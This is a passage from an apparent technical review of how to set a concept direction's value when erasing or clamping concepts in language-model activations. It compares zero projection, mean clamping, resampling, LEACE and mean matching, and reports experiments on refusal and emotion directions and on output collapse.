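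The new component is independent of the input, so it contains no information about whether that input had the concept. Both class means become (8, 2), which satisfies linear guardedness. The mean squared change is 10, twice that of clamping to the dataset mean, because the replacement varies as much as the original did.

Resampling also breaks the correlation between the two entries. Among concept-absent inputs, a high second entry usually comes with a high first entry, so (8, 4) is about 200 times as likely as (4, 4). When resampling takes the first entry from another concept-absent input, the two pairs become equally likely, so two individually ordinary values can form an unusual pair.

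Resampling also puts the concept back at random, which is a bigger problem for concept removal. In a balanced dataset, half of the inputs without the concept receive a component from an input that has it. The input (5, 2) might become (10, 2), and later layers would then respond as if the concept were clearly present. Drawing only from inputs without the concept prevents this. The first entry then has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1, as it does on unmodified inputs without the concept, but it is still uncorrelated with the second.

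Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe a remedy for the broken correlations, taken from research on input features. Researchers draw the replacement from the values that are likely given the rest of the input, for example replacing a pixel with one that fits the surrounding patch. For a concept-absent version of (11, 3), this means drawing the first entry from a bell curve with mean 6.5 and standard deviation 0.87. The remedy works less well inside a network because, as they point out, the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value. If the same holds for the component along r, a draw that fits all the other coordinates would be close to the original component, so the concept would remain.

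### Causal probing with independent components

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, use resampling to measure how well a direction captures a concept. They split the representation from which a language model predicts its next word into a component along the concept direction and a remainder. Testing whether the remainder still reveals the concept can mislead, as they show with an invented vocabulary. Suppose 70% of verbs are "goes" and 30% are "walk", so that "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Knowing which verb the context calls for then reveals its number. Even if the researcher has found exactly the right direction, the remainder therefore contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing all of it would require erasing the information about which verb to use.

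One solution is to draw the concept component and the remainder independently, from different contexts. This deliberately produces combinations that never occur in ordinary use, such as the remainder for "walk" with a singular component. If the direction is right, the number of the predicted word should depend on the component, not the remainder.

The researchers used LEACE to find the directions. By their measure, erasing the direction for verb number removed 78% of the information about number in GPT-2 large and 76% in Llama 2, with almost no loss of other information about the next word. The average over all the concepts and models they tried was 64%. They could not tell whether the remaining information was due to a flawed direction or a nonlinear encoding. Optimising the measure directly would take too much computation, because it involves nested sums over all representations.

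Guerner and colleagues also use resampling to set a concept to a chosen value. To make the next verb singular, they draw components from contexts that require a singular verb and average the model's predictions over the draws. Clamping to the singular mean would instead average the components first and run the model once. The two methods give the same result if the rest of the network is linear in the component, but not otherwise, as the neuron max(0, x₁ − 9) illustrates.

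When choosing between singular and plural verb forms, models edited with this method produced the intended form almost as reliably as the unedited models chose the correct one. For grammatical gender in a small French model, the method did worse than erasure alone. The researchers also used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food. They compared how each edit to the model changed a sentiment classifier's output with how the rewriting changed it. For BERT, with sentiment on a five-point scale, plain erasure gave an error of 0.77 in the direction of the predicted change, and setting the concept along LEACE's direction gave 0.58. For GPT-2, the error was close to 1 with both methods.

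These experiments compare setting a concept with erasing it, but not with clamping it to the mean of the same class, so the improvement may come from choosing a definite value rather than from letting that value vary. The next-word experiments are also a mild test of unnatural combinations, because only the output layer comes after the edit.

### Shifts that depend on the label

Oracle LEACE keeps each input's own variation and moves only the class means. For a binary concept, EleutherAI gives the formula

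x' = x + (p − z)δ

where z is 1 if the input has the concept and 0 if not, and p is the share of inputs that have it. The derivation is a regression that predicts the activation from the label. The prediction for each input is its class mean. Subtracting it leaves the input's deviation from that mean, and adding the dataset mean μ centres all the deviations on the same point.

In the example, p is ½ and δ is (4, 0), so (11, 3) becomes (9, 3) and (5, 2) becomes (7, 2). Both classes now have mean (8, 2), and the variances and correlation within each class do not change. If both classes are normally distributed, their edited distributions are identical, so even a nonlinear classifier cannot tell them apart.

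The oracle version moves every input by exactly two units, so its mean squared change is 4, compared with 4.75 for LEACE. LEACE has to estimate from each input's activation how far to move it, and in doing so it also removes variation unrelated to the concept. EleutherAI proves that no edit achieving linear guardedness has a smaller mean squared change than the oracle version, whatever the weighting of the coordinates.

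The disadvantage is that the edit can backfire and make the concept easier to learn, as EleutherAI observed when it trained new networks on such data. For example, suppose the first entry takes only whole values and the class means differ by 1.5. With classes of equal size, the edit adds 0.75 to inputs without the concept and subtracts 0.75 from inputs with it, so a 7 becomes 7.75 or 6.25. A 7 could belong to either class before the edit, but afterwards the fractional part identifies the class of every input, even though the class means are equal.

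Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, later found the same effect with QLEACE, a related method that uses the labels to give all classes the same covariance as well as the same mean. They trained classifiers on labelled image datasets edited with QLEACE. Swin and ConvNeXt, two modern image architectures, at first learned slowly on the edited CIFAR-10 images, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply and ended lower than on the unedited images. Simpler feedforward networks learned more slowly throughout, and ordinary LEACE slowed learning in every architecture.

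The long delay is consistent with EleutherAI's suspicion that the oracle version is best suited to frozen models. Even on a frozen model, though, oracle LEACE centres the edited activations on (8, 2), between the two classes, so the objection to clamping to the dataset mean applies to it too, although it preserves the spread.

### Matching the concept-absent distribution

A label-dependent edit can also move only the inputs that have the concept. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the smallest affine edit of this kind that makes the two class means equal. It subtracts δ from inputs with the concept, so (11, 3) becomes (7, 3), and leaves the others, such as (5, 2), unchanged. The next table compares the results with ordinary concept-absent inputs.

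| Edit | (11, 3) becomes | Mean of first entry | Variance of first entry | Covariance with second entry | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, concept-absent inputs only | – | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Clamping to the concept-absent mean | (6, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Resampling from all inputs | (random, 3) | 8 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Resampling from concept-absent inputs | (random, 3) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
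| Oracle LEACE | (9, 3) | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Mean matching | (7, 3) | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |

Mean matching reproduces the concept-absent distribution exactly, but only because both classes have the same covariance matrix in this example. When the matrices differ, a second edit from the same work corrects the covariance too:

x' = μ₀ + A(x − μ₁)

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the means without and with the concept. If Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the corresponding covariance matrices, then

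A = Σ₁^(−1/2)(Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₀Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₁^(−1/2)

For a single coordinate, A is the standard deviation without the concept divided by the standard deviation with it. Suppose the entries were uncorrelated, and the first had a standard deviation of 2 with the concept and 1 without. A first entry of 11, one unit above its class mean of 10, would become 6.5, half a unit above the concept-absent mean of 6. If both classes follow bell curves, this edit turns the concept-present distribution into the concept-absent one with the smallest possible mean squared change.

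Singh and colleagues tested both edits on short biographies, moving the representations of men's biographies to match those of women's biographies. They then trained a classifier to predict profession and measured how much its rate of correct predictions differed between men and women.

| Model | Unedited | LEACE | Mean matching | Mean and covariance matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
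| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Mean matching left about the same gap as LEACE. Matching the covariance as well reduced the gap further and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. After matching both, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours described someone of the same gender, which is the level expected by chance in this dataset. Men's and women's biographies thus differed in the spread of their representations as well as in their average position, and an edit that equalises only the means leaves the difference in spread in place.

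In another experiment, the researchers steered a frozen GPT-2 large away from toxic text. The perplexity of its output, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose from 24.66 to 28.00 with mean matching and to 30.7 with both corrections. Matching more of the distribution reduced fluency slightly more, though some of the rise may reflect a change in topic. The researchers had fitted the edits to the last token of complete sentences but applied them at every step of generation, so they were probably matching the wrong distribution for most tokens.

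Both edits require knowing which inputs have the concept. For gender, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network that was right 96.8% of the time. For toxicity, they checked which class mean the activation was closer to. Mistakes near the boundary may do little harm. In the example, if the classifier wrongly labels (8.5, 2) as having the concept, the edit moves it to (4.5, 2), which is still within the usual range for inputs without the concept.

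### Choosing the constant by the model's loss

Li and Janson still use a constant but reject averages as a way to choose it. Their method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that brings the edited model's predictions closest to those of the unedited model, on average over a dataset. For a direction, the edit is x − r(rᵀx) + a*r, where a* minimises the expected loss. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

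The mean is the best choice if the loss is squared error and the model's output is linear in the component. The neuron max(0, x₁ − 9) is not linear. The constant that minimizes the squared error in its output is about 9.54, which gives the neuron its usual average output of 0.54. The input (11, 3) then becomes (9.54, 3). The loss is 0.67, compared with 0.96 for clamping to 8. Setting the component to 0 also gives a loss of 0.96, because the neuron outputs 0 for both values, even though only 0 is far off-distribution.

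Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a value can harm a model. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needs. Spoofing, as they call it, inserts misleading information, so the model treats the input as a different one or in a way it never treated any input in training. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If it receives the other input's component instead, it gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

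Every replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes the same information, so any loss beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. Resampling cannot do better than the best constant, because its loss is the average of the losses from the constants it draws, and none of those is lower than the best constant's loss.

To measure this difference, Li and Janson replaced the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small, one at a time. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For comparison, they also replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with other names, which changes little except the information the task depends on. The losses in the table measure how far the predictions moved from those of the unedited model.

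| Replacement value | Mean loss | Rank correlation with the changed-names test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Same sentence with other names | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11% of the loss with zero, 33% of that with the mean and 18% of that with resampling. Most of the damage from the usual replacements therefore came from misleading values rather than lost information. Resampling was much worse than the optimal constant, although it uses only values that the network produces. This is good evidence that a value can be in the normal range and still mislead later layers.

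It is less clear how well the result applies to concept directions, because each component in this experiment has many dimensions and the search can adjust all of them. An optimal constant might therefore contain information about the task, such as that the answer should be a name, even if it contains none about the particular sentence. With a single direction, there is only one number to choose, so both this risk and the possible gain should be smaller.

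Optimal ablation also has a different aim from concept removal. It measures how much a model depends on some information, so it uses the constant that best preserves the model's original behaviour. If 90% of the dataset has the concept, that constant will probably be close to the concept-present mean, and the edited model will treat every input as having the concept.

### The reply in favour of constants

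Defenders of a fixed value can reply that a network processes each input separately. A component of 6 is normal for a single input, and giving every other input the same component doesn't change how the network processes this one. The argument is weaker within a text, because attention compares tokens and every token would have the same component. The fixed value also still produces unusual combinations with other coordinates, but Li and Janson argue that almost any edit inside a network produces combinations that never occur naturally, and that these do harm only if later layers respond to them differently.

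Constants are also deterministic, whereas resampling can change the model's answer from one run to the next. Averaging over draws multiplies the computation, and although it works for predicting a single word, a model writing a text has to select one word at a time. If each token used a new draw, the concept could come and go within a sentence. Using one draw for the whole text would avoid this, but that is the same as clamping to a randomly chosen constant.

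Clamping needs labels only when the researcher measures the direction and the baseline. Oracle LEACE needs the true label of every input it edits, and mean matching needs at least a good guess of that label. The label may be available for a finished biography, but halfway through a sentence it may be unclear whether the text will contain the concept.

Finally, after clamping, a retrained probe cannot recover the concept from the component along r. Resampling shares this advantage, but mean matching may not. If the first entry had a standard deviation of 2 with the concept and 1 without it, then after mean matching, values below 3 would be about 50 times as common among inputs that originally had the concept as among those that did not. A nonlinear probe could learn to use this difference.

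## Where each edit puts the activations and how the model responds

Researchers need separate evidence to determine whether an edited activation is off-distribution and whether it does harm. They can study the first question without running the rest of the network, starting with how far ordinary activations lie from the origin.

### The shared offset

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe the activations of language models as offset from the origin in a consistent direction. They write an activation as

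x = αf + b + v

Here f represents a concept, α is the amount of it, b is an offset that all activations share, and v is everything else about the input. Earlier work found such an offset at every layer of GPT-2 small and BERT, and a later study replicated the finding in a range of open models.

The offset can be large enough to hide a concept. At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the researchers averaged the activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then listed the words whose output vectors best matched each average. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". Mean-centring, which subtracts the average activation on general text, changed the fantasy list to words like "enchanted" and "magical" and the sports list to words like "victorious" and "cheering".

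In an earlier blog post, *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) reported that activations in GPT-2 XL point in fairly different directions at first but become much more alike after the first layer. This suggests that the layers create much of the offset, although the measurement used only ten sequences. ojorgensen also guesses that the offset lets the network distinguish weak features from strong ones. Normalisation discards an activation's length, so if f is a feature's unit direction, 0.5f and 5f would become identical without an offset. Adding an offset of length 10 perpendicular to f gives them components along f of about 0.05 and 0.45 after division by length. If the guess is right, an edit that removes part of the offset also changes how strongly later layers respond to other features.

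None of this shows whether zero is a bad value along a particular concept direction r. Zero projection removes only the mean's component along r, which is the mean's length times the cosine of the angle between them. If the two are perpendicular, the edit leaves the mean unchanged, however long it is.

A random direction r in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the mean activation, so a mean of length 100 has a component of about 1.6 along r. If activations typically lie 50 from their mean, spread equally in every direction, their standard deviation along r is about 0.8, and zero is two standard deviations from the mean. When the mean is far from the origin, zero can therefore be mildly unusual even along a random direction.

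The difference in means δ can have this problem too. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels b, but δ need not be perpendicular to b. In the worked example, the cosine between δ and the concept-absent mean is 0.95. The activation still contains b, so projecting it onto r picks up most of b.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that mean-centring a steering vector at layer 15 of GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Mean-centring did not help at every layer, and differences in the size of the offset between layers did not seem to predict where it would help.

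### Zero projection at the last layer

After the last layer, a transformer normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix U that has one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token. With RMSNorm, whose learned scaling factors form a diagonal matrix G, the scores for an activation x with d entries are

ℓ(x) = √d · UGx / ‖x‖

Dang and Ngo show that zero projection has an exact effect here. Let κ = rᵀx/‖x‖ be the cosine between the activation and the direction. The edit subtracts κ‖x‖r from the activation, which shortens it to ‖x‖√(1 − κ²). Substituting both gives

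ℓ(x') = [ℓ(x) − √d · κ · UGr] / √(1 − κ²)

The vector UGr is the same for every input, so zero projection adds a fixed bias to the output scores, scaled by the cosine between the activation and the direction. Dividing by √(1 − κ²) multiplies all scores by the same factor, so it never changes which token scores highest.

Suppose the vocabulary in the worked example has two tokens and UG is the identity matrix, so that each token's score is one entry of the normalized activation. For the concept-absent mean (6, 2), κ is 0.95 and the scores are 1.34 and 0.45. Zero projection lowers the first score to 0 and raises the second to 1.41. The top-scoring token for an average input without the concept changes from the first to the second because r points almost the same way as the activation.

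Dang and Ngo summarise this risk with two numbers. One is the overlap ω, the absolute cosine between r and the average of the concept-absent activations after each is scaled to the same length. Because these activations cluster around a common direction, their average cosine with r is close to ω or −ω. When ω is near zero, the edit does little to ordinary text on average, as in the models whose harmless prompts project to about zero.

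The collapse index compares the bias with the model's own preferences:

β = √d · |κ| · (standard deviation of UGr) / (standard deviation of ℓ(x))

Both standard deviations are taken across the vocabulary. When β is well below 1, the bias only slightly reorders the tokens. When β is above 1, the bias tends to outweigh the context, and the same few tokens rank highest at every step.

### Eight models and three edits

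Dang and Ngo tested this account on eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their main concept was refusal, with harmless prompts as the concept-absent class. For each model they drew six calibration sets of 256 prompts per class, and they always took the model's highest-scoring token. The formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited model's reply on 96.1% of prompts overall, but on only 82.1% for Gemma-2-9B.

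They report the average cosines behind the overlap for four of the models. The last column below uses these cosines to estimate the concept level that a zero projection represents, on a scale where 0 is the concept-absent mean and 1 is the concept-present mean. The estimate is approximate because the level formula uses projections rather than cosines.

| Model | Overlap | Mean cosine, concept absent | Mean cosine, concept present | Level at zero |
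|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | −0.21 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 | −1.8 |

Zero projection puts the activations in a different position relative to the two classes in each model family. On the Qwen model, zero is the concept-absent mean. On the two Llamas, it falls between the classes, where the concept is a third to a half present. On Gemma-2-9B, it lies outside both classes, slightly further out than in the worked example. The overlap alone cannot distinguish the Llamas from Gemma, because it is an absolute value and does not show which side of the concept-absent mean zero is on.

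The experiment compared zero projection with two alternatives. One was clamping to the concept-absent mean along the same direction. The other, centring, removes the shared mean from the direction and then sets the projection to zero along what is left:

r_c = (r − (rᵀμ̂)μ̂) / ‖r − (rᵀμ̂)μ̂‖

where μ̂ is the average direction of concept-absent activations. Since r_c is perpendicular to μ̂, the average concept-absent input now has a component of zero, and the origin becomes a suitable reference point.

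Dang and Ngo counted an output as repetitive if it was at least 200 bytes long and a compression program could shrink it to less than a fifth of its length. Ordinary prose shrinks to about half. They also gave each model 100 harmless prompts and counted an answer as rewritten if its text was less than 50% similar to the unedited model's answer. The collapse index in the table is for concept-present prompts, and the last four columns are percentages.

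| Model | Overlap | Collapse index, zero | Repetitive, zero | Rewritten, zero | Rewritten, clamping | Rewritten, centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 0.29 | 3 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0 | 67.5 | 55.0 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 0.90 | 1 | 87.5 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
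| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0 | 45.8 | 72.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 1.03 | 50 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 32.8 |

On Gemma-2-9B, zero projection made half of the outputs repetitive. Centring and clamping each reduced this to 1%. The comparison between zero projection and clamping covers many prompts and uses the same direction, layer and token positions, so it is stronger evidence than the RWKV failure that the constant itself can determine whether a model stays coherent.

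The collapse index exceeded 1 only for this model under zero projection, and one case can't establish a threshold. A test with weaker edits suggests collapse sets in gradually. When Dang and Ngo removed only three quarters of the component on Gemma-2-9B, 20% of outputs were repetitive at an index of about 0.77. Gemma-2-2B stayed coherent at a higher index, 0.90, so the index is useful as a warning but doesn't mark a sharp boundary.

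In models where the overlap was below 0.05, the three edits had similar effects, except that clamping led to somewhat more rewriting on Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher could set the projection to zero in those models with little concern.

None of the three edits changed accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU by more than 0.7 points, even where zero projection changed 88% of harmless answers. Evidently, a bias can change most of a model's prose with little effect on how accurately it chooses among four options. So the good benchmark scores of the 13 chat models edited with zero projection are weak evidence that their ordinary text stayed the same.

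A changed answer can be as helpful as the original. A judge model compared edited with unedited answers, and the net preference stayed within 10 percentage points of zero in all but one case. The exception was clamping on Gemma-2-9B, where the unedited answers led by 23.5 points.

### Why clamping rewrote more than centring

On the two Llamas and Gemma-2-9B, clamping rewrote a share of harmless answers 39 to 46 percentage points higher than centring did. This counts against using a baseline, because clamping used the concept-absent mean, the value that advocates of a baseline recommend.

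Dang and Ngo trace the difference to variation that ordinary texts share. Let a be an activation's component along the shared mean direction μ̂, and γ its component along r_c. If the sign of μ̂ makes its cosine with r positive, then

r = ωμ̂ + √(1 − ω²) r_c

and the amount that clamping removes from an activation is

ω(a − ā) + √(1 − ω²) γ

where ā is the average of a on concept-absent inputs. The first term averages zero but varies from one ordinary input to the next. Clamping removes that variation, although it may have nothing to do with the concept, and centring leaves it alone.

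In the worked example, the activation (7.2, 2.4) is the concept-absent mean made 20% longer. Normalisation removes the extra length, so the activation and the mean give the same scores. Clamping the first entry to 6 produces (6, 2.4), which points in a different direction and so gives different scores. Centring leaves (7.2, 2.4) unchanged. On harmless prompts for Gemma-2-9B, the strength of the edit varied about twice as much with clamping (standard deviation 0.088, in units of the cosine) as with centring (0.043).

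Token position may explain why clamping also rewrote 27 points more of the answers than zero projection on both Llamas, which frozen variation does not explain. Dang and Ngo measured the baseline at the last token of the prompt and applied it to every generated token. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report that this baseline was misplaced by +0.21 in cosine on generated text. The concept-absent mean at the end of the prompt was −0.21, so the typical value during generation was probably close to zero. If so, zero was the better constant for most of each answer. For Gemma-2-9B, the same interpretation gives a typical value of about 0.25 during generation, nearly as far from the baseline of 0.44 as from zero, and the two edits rewrote almost the same share of answers.

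To measure how much of the problem came from the baseline's position, Dang and Ngo refitted it on generated text. They then divided each edit's average strength on concept-present inputs by its average strength on harmless text. Refitting raised this ratio for clamping from 3.2 to 14.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, where centring reached 28.3, and from 1.6 to 3.4 on Gemma-2-9B, where centring reached 6.5. A well-placed baseline therefore closed part of the gap, and the frozen variation probably accounts for much of the rest. The rewriting figures make clamping look weaker than it is, since a separate baseline for generated text would have been easy to fit.

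Centring has its own drawback because it leaves a gap between the class means, so a linear classifier can still find the concept. In the worked example, r_c is (0.32, −0.95), and zero projection along it leaves the concept-absent mean at (6, 2) but moves the concept-present mean from (10, 2) to (9.6, 3.2). In general, the remaining gap is ω‖δ‖, which is 47% of the original gap for Gemma-2-9B.

The remaining gap lies along the shared mean, so (6, 2) and (9.6, 3.2) point in the same direction, and RMSNorm makes them identical. Centring therefore suits the last layer, where the output depends only on direction. After an edit in the middle of the network, the gap can still affect the output, because the residual stream carries the unnormalised activation forward and later layers add to it.

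### Four emotions

To check whether the result was specific to refusal, Dang and Ngo repeated the analysis with directions for happy, sad, angry and afraid. For each emotion, they took 120 short stories that implied it without naming it and contrasted them with stories about the other three. In all eight models, the four emotions ranked in the same order by the size of their direction's overlap and by how much centring reduced unwanted changes to the other emotions' stories.

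The overlap depends on both the model and the concept. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was 0.13 for refusal and 0.33 for happiness. Zero projection along the happiness direction changed the highest-scoring next token at 36.9% of positions in stories about other emotions, and centring lowered this to 12.8%.

The edits removed little emotion. At normal strength, the share of stories that a judge model assigned to the target emotion fell by an average of only 2.9 points across three models and all three edits. Tripling the strength of the centred edit removed 60% of the emotion's words but lowered that share by 19 points. In the worst case, zero projection at the same tripled strength made 55% of the stories repetitive, as Gemma-2-9B began to loop on emotion words.

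An edit at the last layer mostly changes which words are available, since earlier layers have already determined what the story is about. In these stories, for example, characters express anger by shouting, and the tokens the anger direction affects most are closing quotation marks. Removing the direction took out the dialogue and moved the anger into the narration.

The study's main limit is that its formula holds only after the last layer, for one direction at a time and for a model that always picks its top token. If the model samples instead, the factor 1/√(1 − κ²) sharpens its choices, by about a third at the cosine of 0.68 found in Gemma-2-9B. Most edits that researchers use act earlier, so their effects pass through attention and later nonlinear layers, which could amplify or absorb an odd value.

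### How far an activation can move

Some evidence from GPT-2 small suggests that later layers absorb a good deal of change to earlier activations. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) rotated activations from an early layer by increasing angles towards random points, keeping their length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. He calls this flat region a plateau and suggests that the network corrects small errors because it stores many features in overlapping directions and has to tolerate interference between them.

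He then started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. These had no plateau, and the predictions changed as soon as the rotation began. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) instead built activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These activations came closer to real ones but still lacked the characteristic plateaus.

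Both results matter for edits that try to match the concept-absent distribution, because an edit can reproduce the mean and covariance of ordinary activations exactly and still produce points that the network does not treat as ordinary. Artificial activations are a harsher test than an edit to one direction, though, since an edited activation keeps all its other coordinates.

The plateau also gives a rough scale for judging zero projection, which rotates an activation by the angle whose sine is |κ|. The rotation is about 12° when |κ| is 0.2 and reaches 40° when |κ| is 0.64. In the worked example, zero projection rotates the concept-absent mean by 72°, while clamping the concept-present mean to 6 rotates it by only 7°. If the middle layers of larger models have plateaus of similar width, zero projection would often be harmless there even when zero is many standard deviations from the mean.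 But the 40° figure comes from random directions in one small model, and a network may be unusually sensitive to a concept direction.

Heimersheim initially reported that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving it towards a random one with matched mean and covariance. He took this as a sign that the network responds more to directions made of real features. He later added a note that he was less confident in this result because he and a co-author had found a flaw in the comparison.

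Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, explain the flaw. The direction from one activation to another is the target minus the starting point, so every step along it also subtracts some of the original activation. They built new directions from the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves the original out, and tested both kinds at layer 6 on about two million tokens. Directions that subtracted the original changed the predictions more than those that did not. Without that subtraction, real and random targets had almost the same effect, though the plateaus still appeared.

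The correction matters for concept removal because zero projection also subtracts part of the original activation. If subtracting part of an activation disturbs a network more than adding an unrelated vector of the same length, then a control that adds a random vector is too mild and would make the removed concept look more important than it is. A better control subtracts an equally large part of the same activation along an unrelated direction.

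### Familiar output from an unfamiliar computation

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask when an off-distribution activation undermines a conclusion. They examined three common ways of editing activations, including adding a difference in means, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution by more than natural samples differ from one another. They did not test zero projection or clamping, but part of their argument covers any edit that replaces some coordinates and keeps the others.

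Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius R. Combining the first entry of a point on the right edge with the second entry of a point at the top gives a point at distance √2·R from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem. Clamping can also move activations outside the disc, since a point at the top stays inside only if its new first entry equals that of the centre. This favours a central baseline over one that merely falls within the ordinary range.

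They call a divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it, as when a weight matrix maps the added vector to zero. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that stays silent on natural inputs. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network outputs class A when the sum of the three units is positive, and class B otherwise. The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. u₃ is zero on all four. The difference in means is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs A, as intended, but only because u₃ is now active. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the edit had reproduced the way the network normally recognises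 A.

Removal can go wrong in the same network without u₃. The table shows the sum of the units when the edit acts along δ to remove concept A.

| Input | Unedited | Zero projection | Clamping to the mean of class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Zero lies a third of the way from the mean of B to the mean of A, so the model still classifies both A inputs as A after zero projection. Clamping to the mean of B prevents this for both inputs. However, each edit makes the model classify the last input as A, although that input never had the concept. Its component was below the class average, and raising it to either constant pushes u₁ past its threshold. The concept-absent mean is a better value than zero here, but it still gives the wrong result for one input in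 four.

Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can do damage that appears only in some contexts. They give the network a second input, which normally has to exceed 1 to change the answer to a third class, C. After the edit, 0.75 is enough, so the edit looks safe in any context where this input stays below 0.75. Coherent text on a few dozen prompts is therefore limited evidence that a constant suits the network.

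### A conclusion that reversed

The choice between zero and a mean can also change what a researcher concludes about a network. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one sparse autoencoder feature responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Setting one attention head's output to zero cut this feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head drives the feature. Replacing the output with its average over the test prompts instead raised the activity by 7%.

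Zeroing the head removes its constant contribution as well as its variation, so the large drop mostly reflects the missing constant. The feature depends on that constant much as a neuron depends on its bias. Other results held when the baseline changed. For example, both edits to a different head reduced a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30%.

This experiment covers one layer of one model, and its exact percentages come from a single run. It also replaces a head's entire output rather than one component of the residual stream, so zeroing it discards the average in every dimension. The disagreement should usually be smaller with a single direction, though it can still be large, as in the Gemma-2-9B result.

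### Checks before choosing a value

The easiest check is to measure the concept-absent mean m and standard deviation s of the projection wherever the edit will act, including on generated tokens. The ratio |m|/s measures how unusual a projection of zero is when the concept is absent, and the level −m/‖δ‖ shows whether the model resembles Qwen2.5-7B, the two Llamas or Gemma-2-9B.

The same data show whether any constant is a suitable clamping value. If an activation's component along the shared mean predicts much of its component along r on ordinary text, clamping will erase variation that has little to do with the concept. Centring avoids this at the last layer. At other layers, predicting the component along r from the other coordinates, as LEACE does, is a better candidate if there is enough data to fit the predictor.

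Next, one can run concept-absent inputs through the model while moving the constant in small steps from zero to m and then to the concept-present mean, recording how far the predictions shift. These inputs need no edit, so any shift is a side effect. A flat curve between zero and m suggests that both values lie on one plateau and the choice between them hardly matters, while a steep rise towards zero is a reason to use m. At the last layer, the formula gives both this curve and the collapse index without generating any text.

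For edits deeper in the network, Grant and colleagues propose a test of whether the unnatural part of an edited activation affects the model's output. The test finds the nearest natural activations, fits a flat surface through them, and takes the vector from that surface to the edited point. If the unnatural part has no effect, adding this vector to many other natural activations should leave the output unchanged. They warn that the test is approximate and can miss effects that depend on context. In networks with ReLU units, another useful check is to count the units that switch on after the edit but never on natural inputs.

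Finally, researchers should have the edited model write freely on varied ordinary prompts, then count the repetitive outputs and the answers that differ from the unedited model's. Repeating the main experiment with a second constant takes little extra work. If the effect of removing a concept appears when the component is set to zero but disappears when it is set to the concept-absent mean, the choice of constant caused the effect, not the loss of the concept.

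## Whether the concept is still recoverable after the edit

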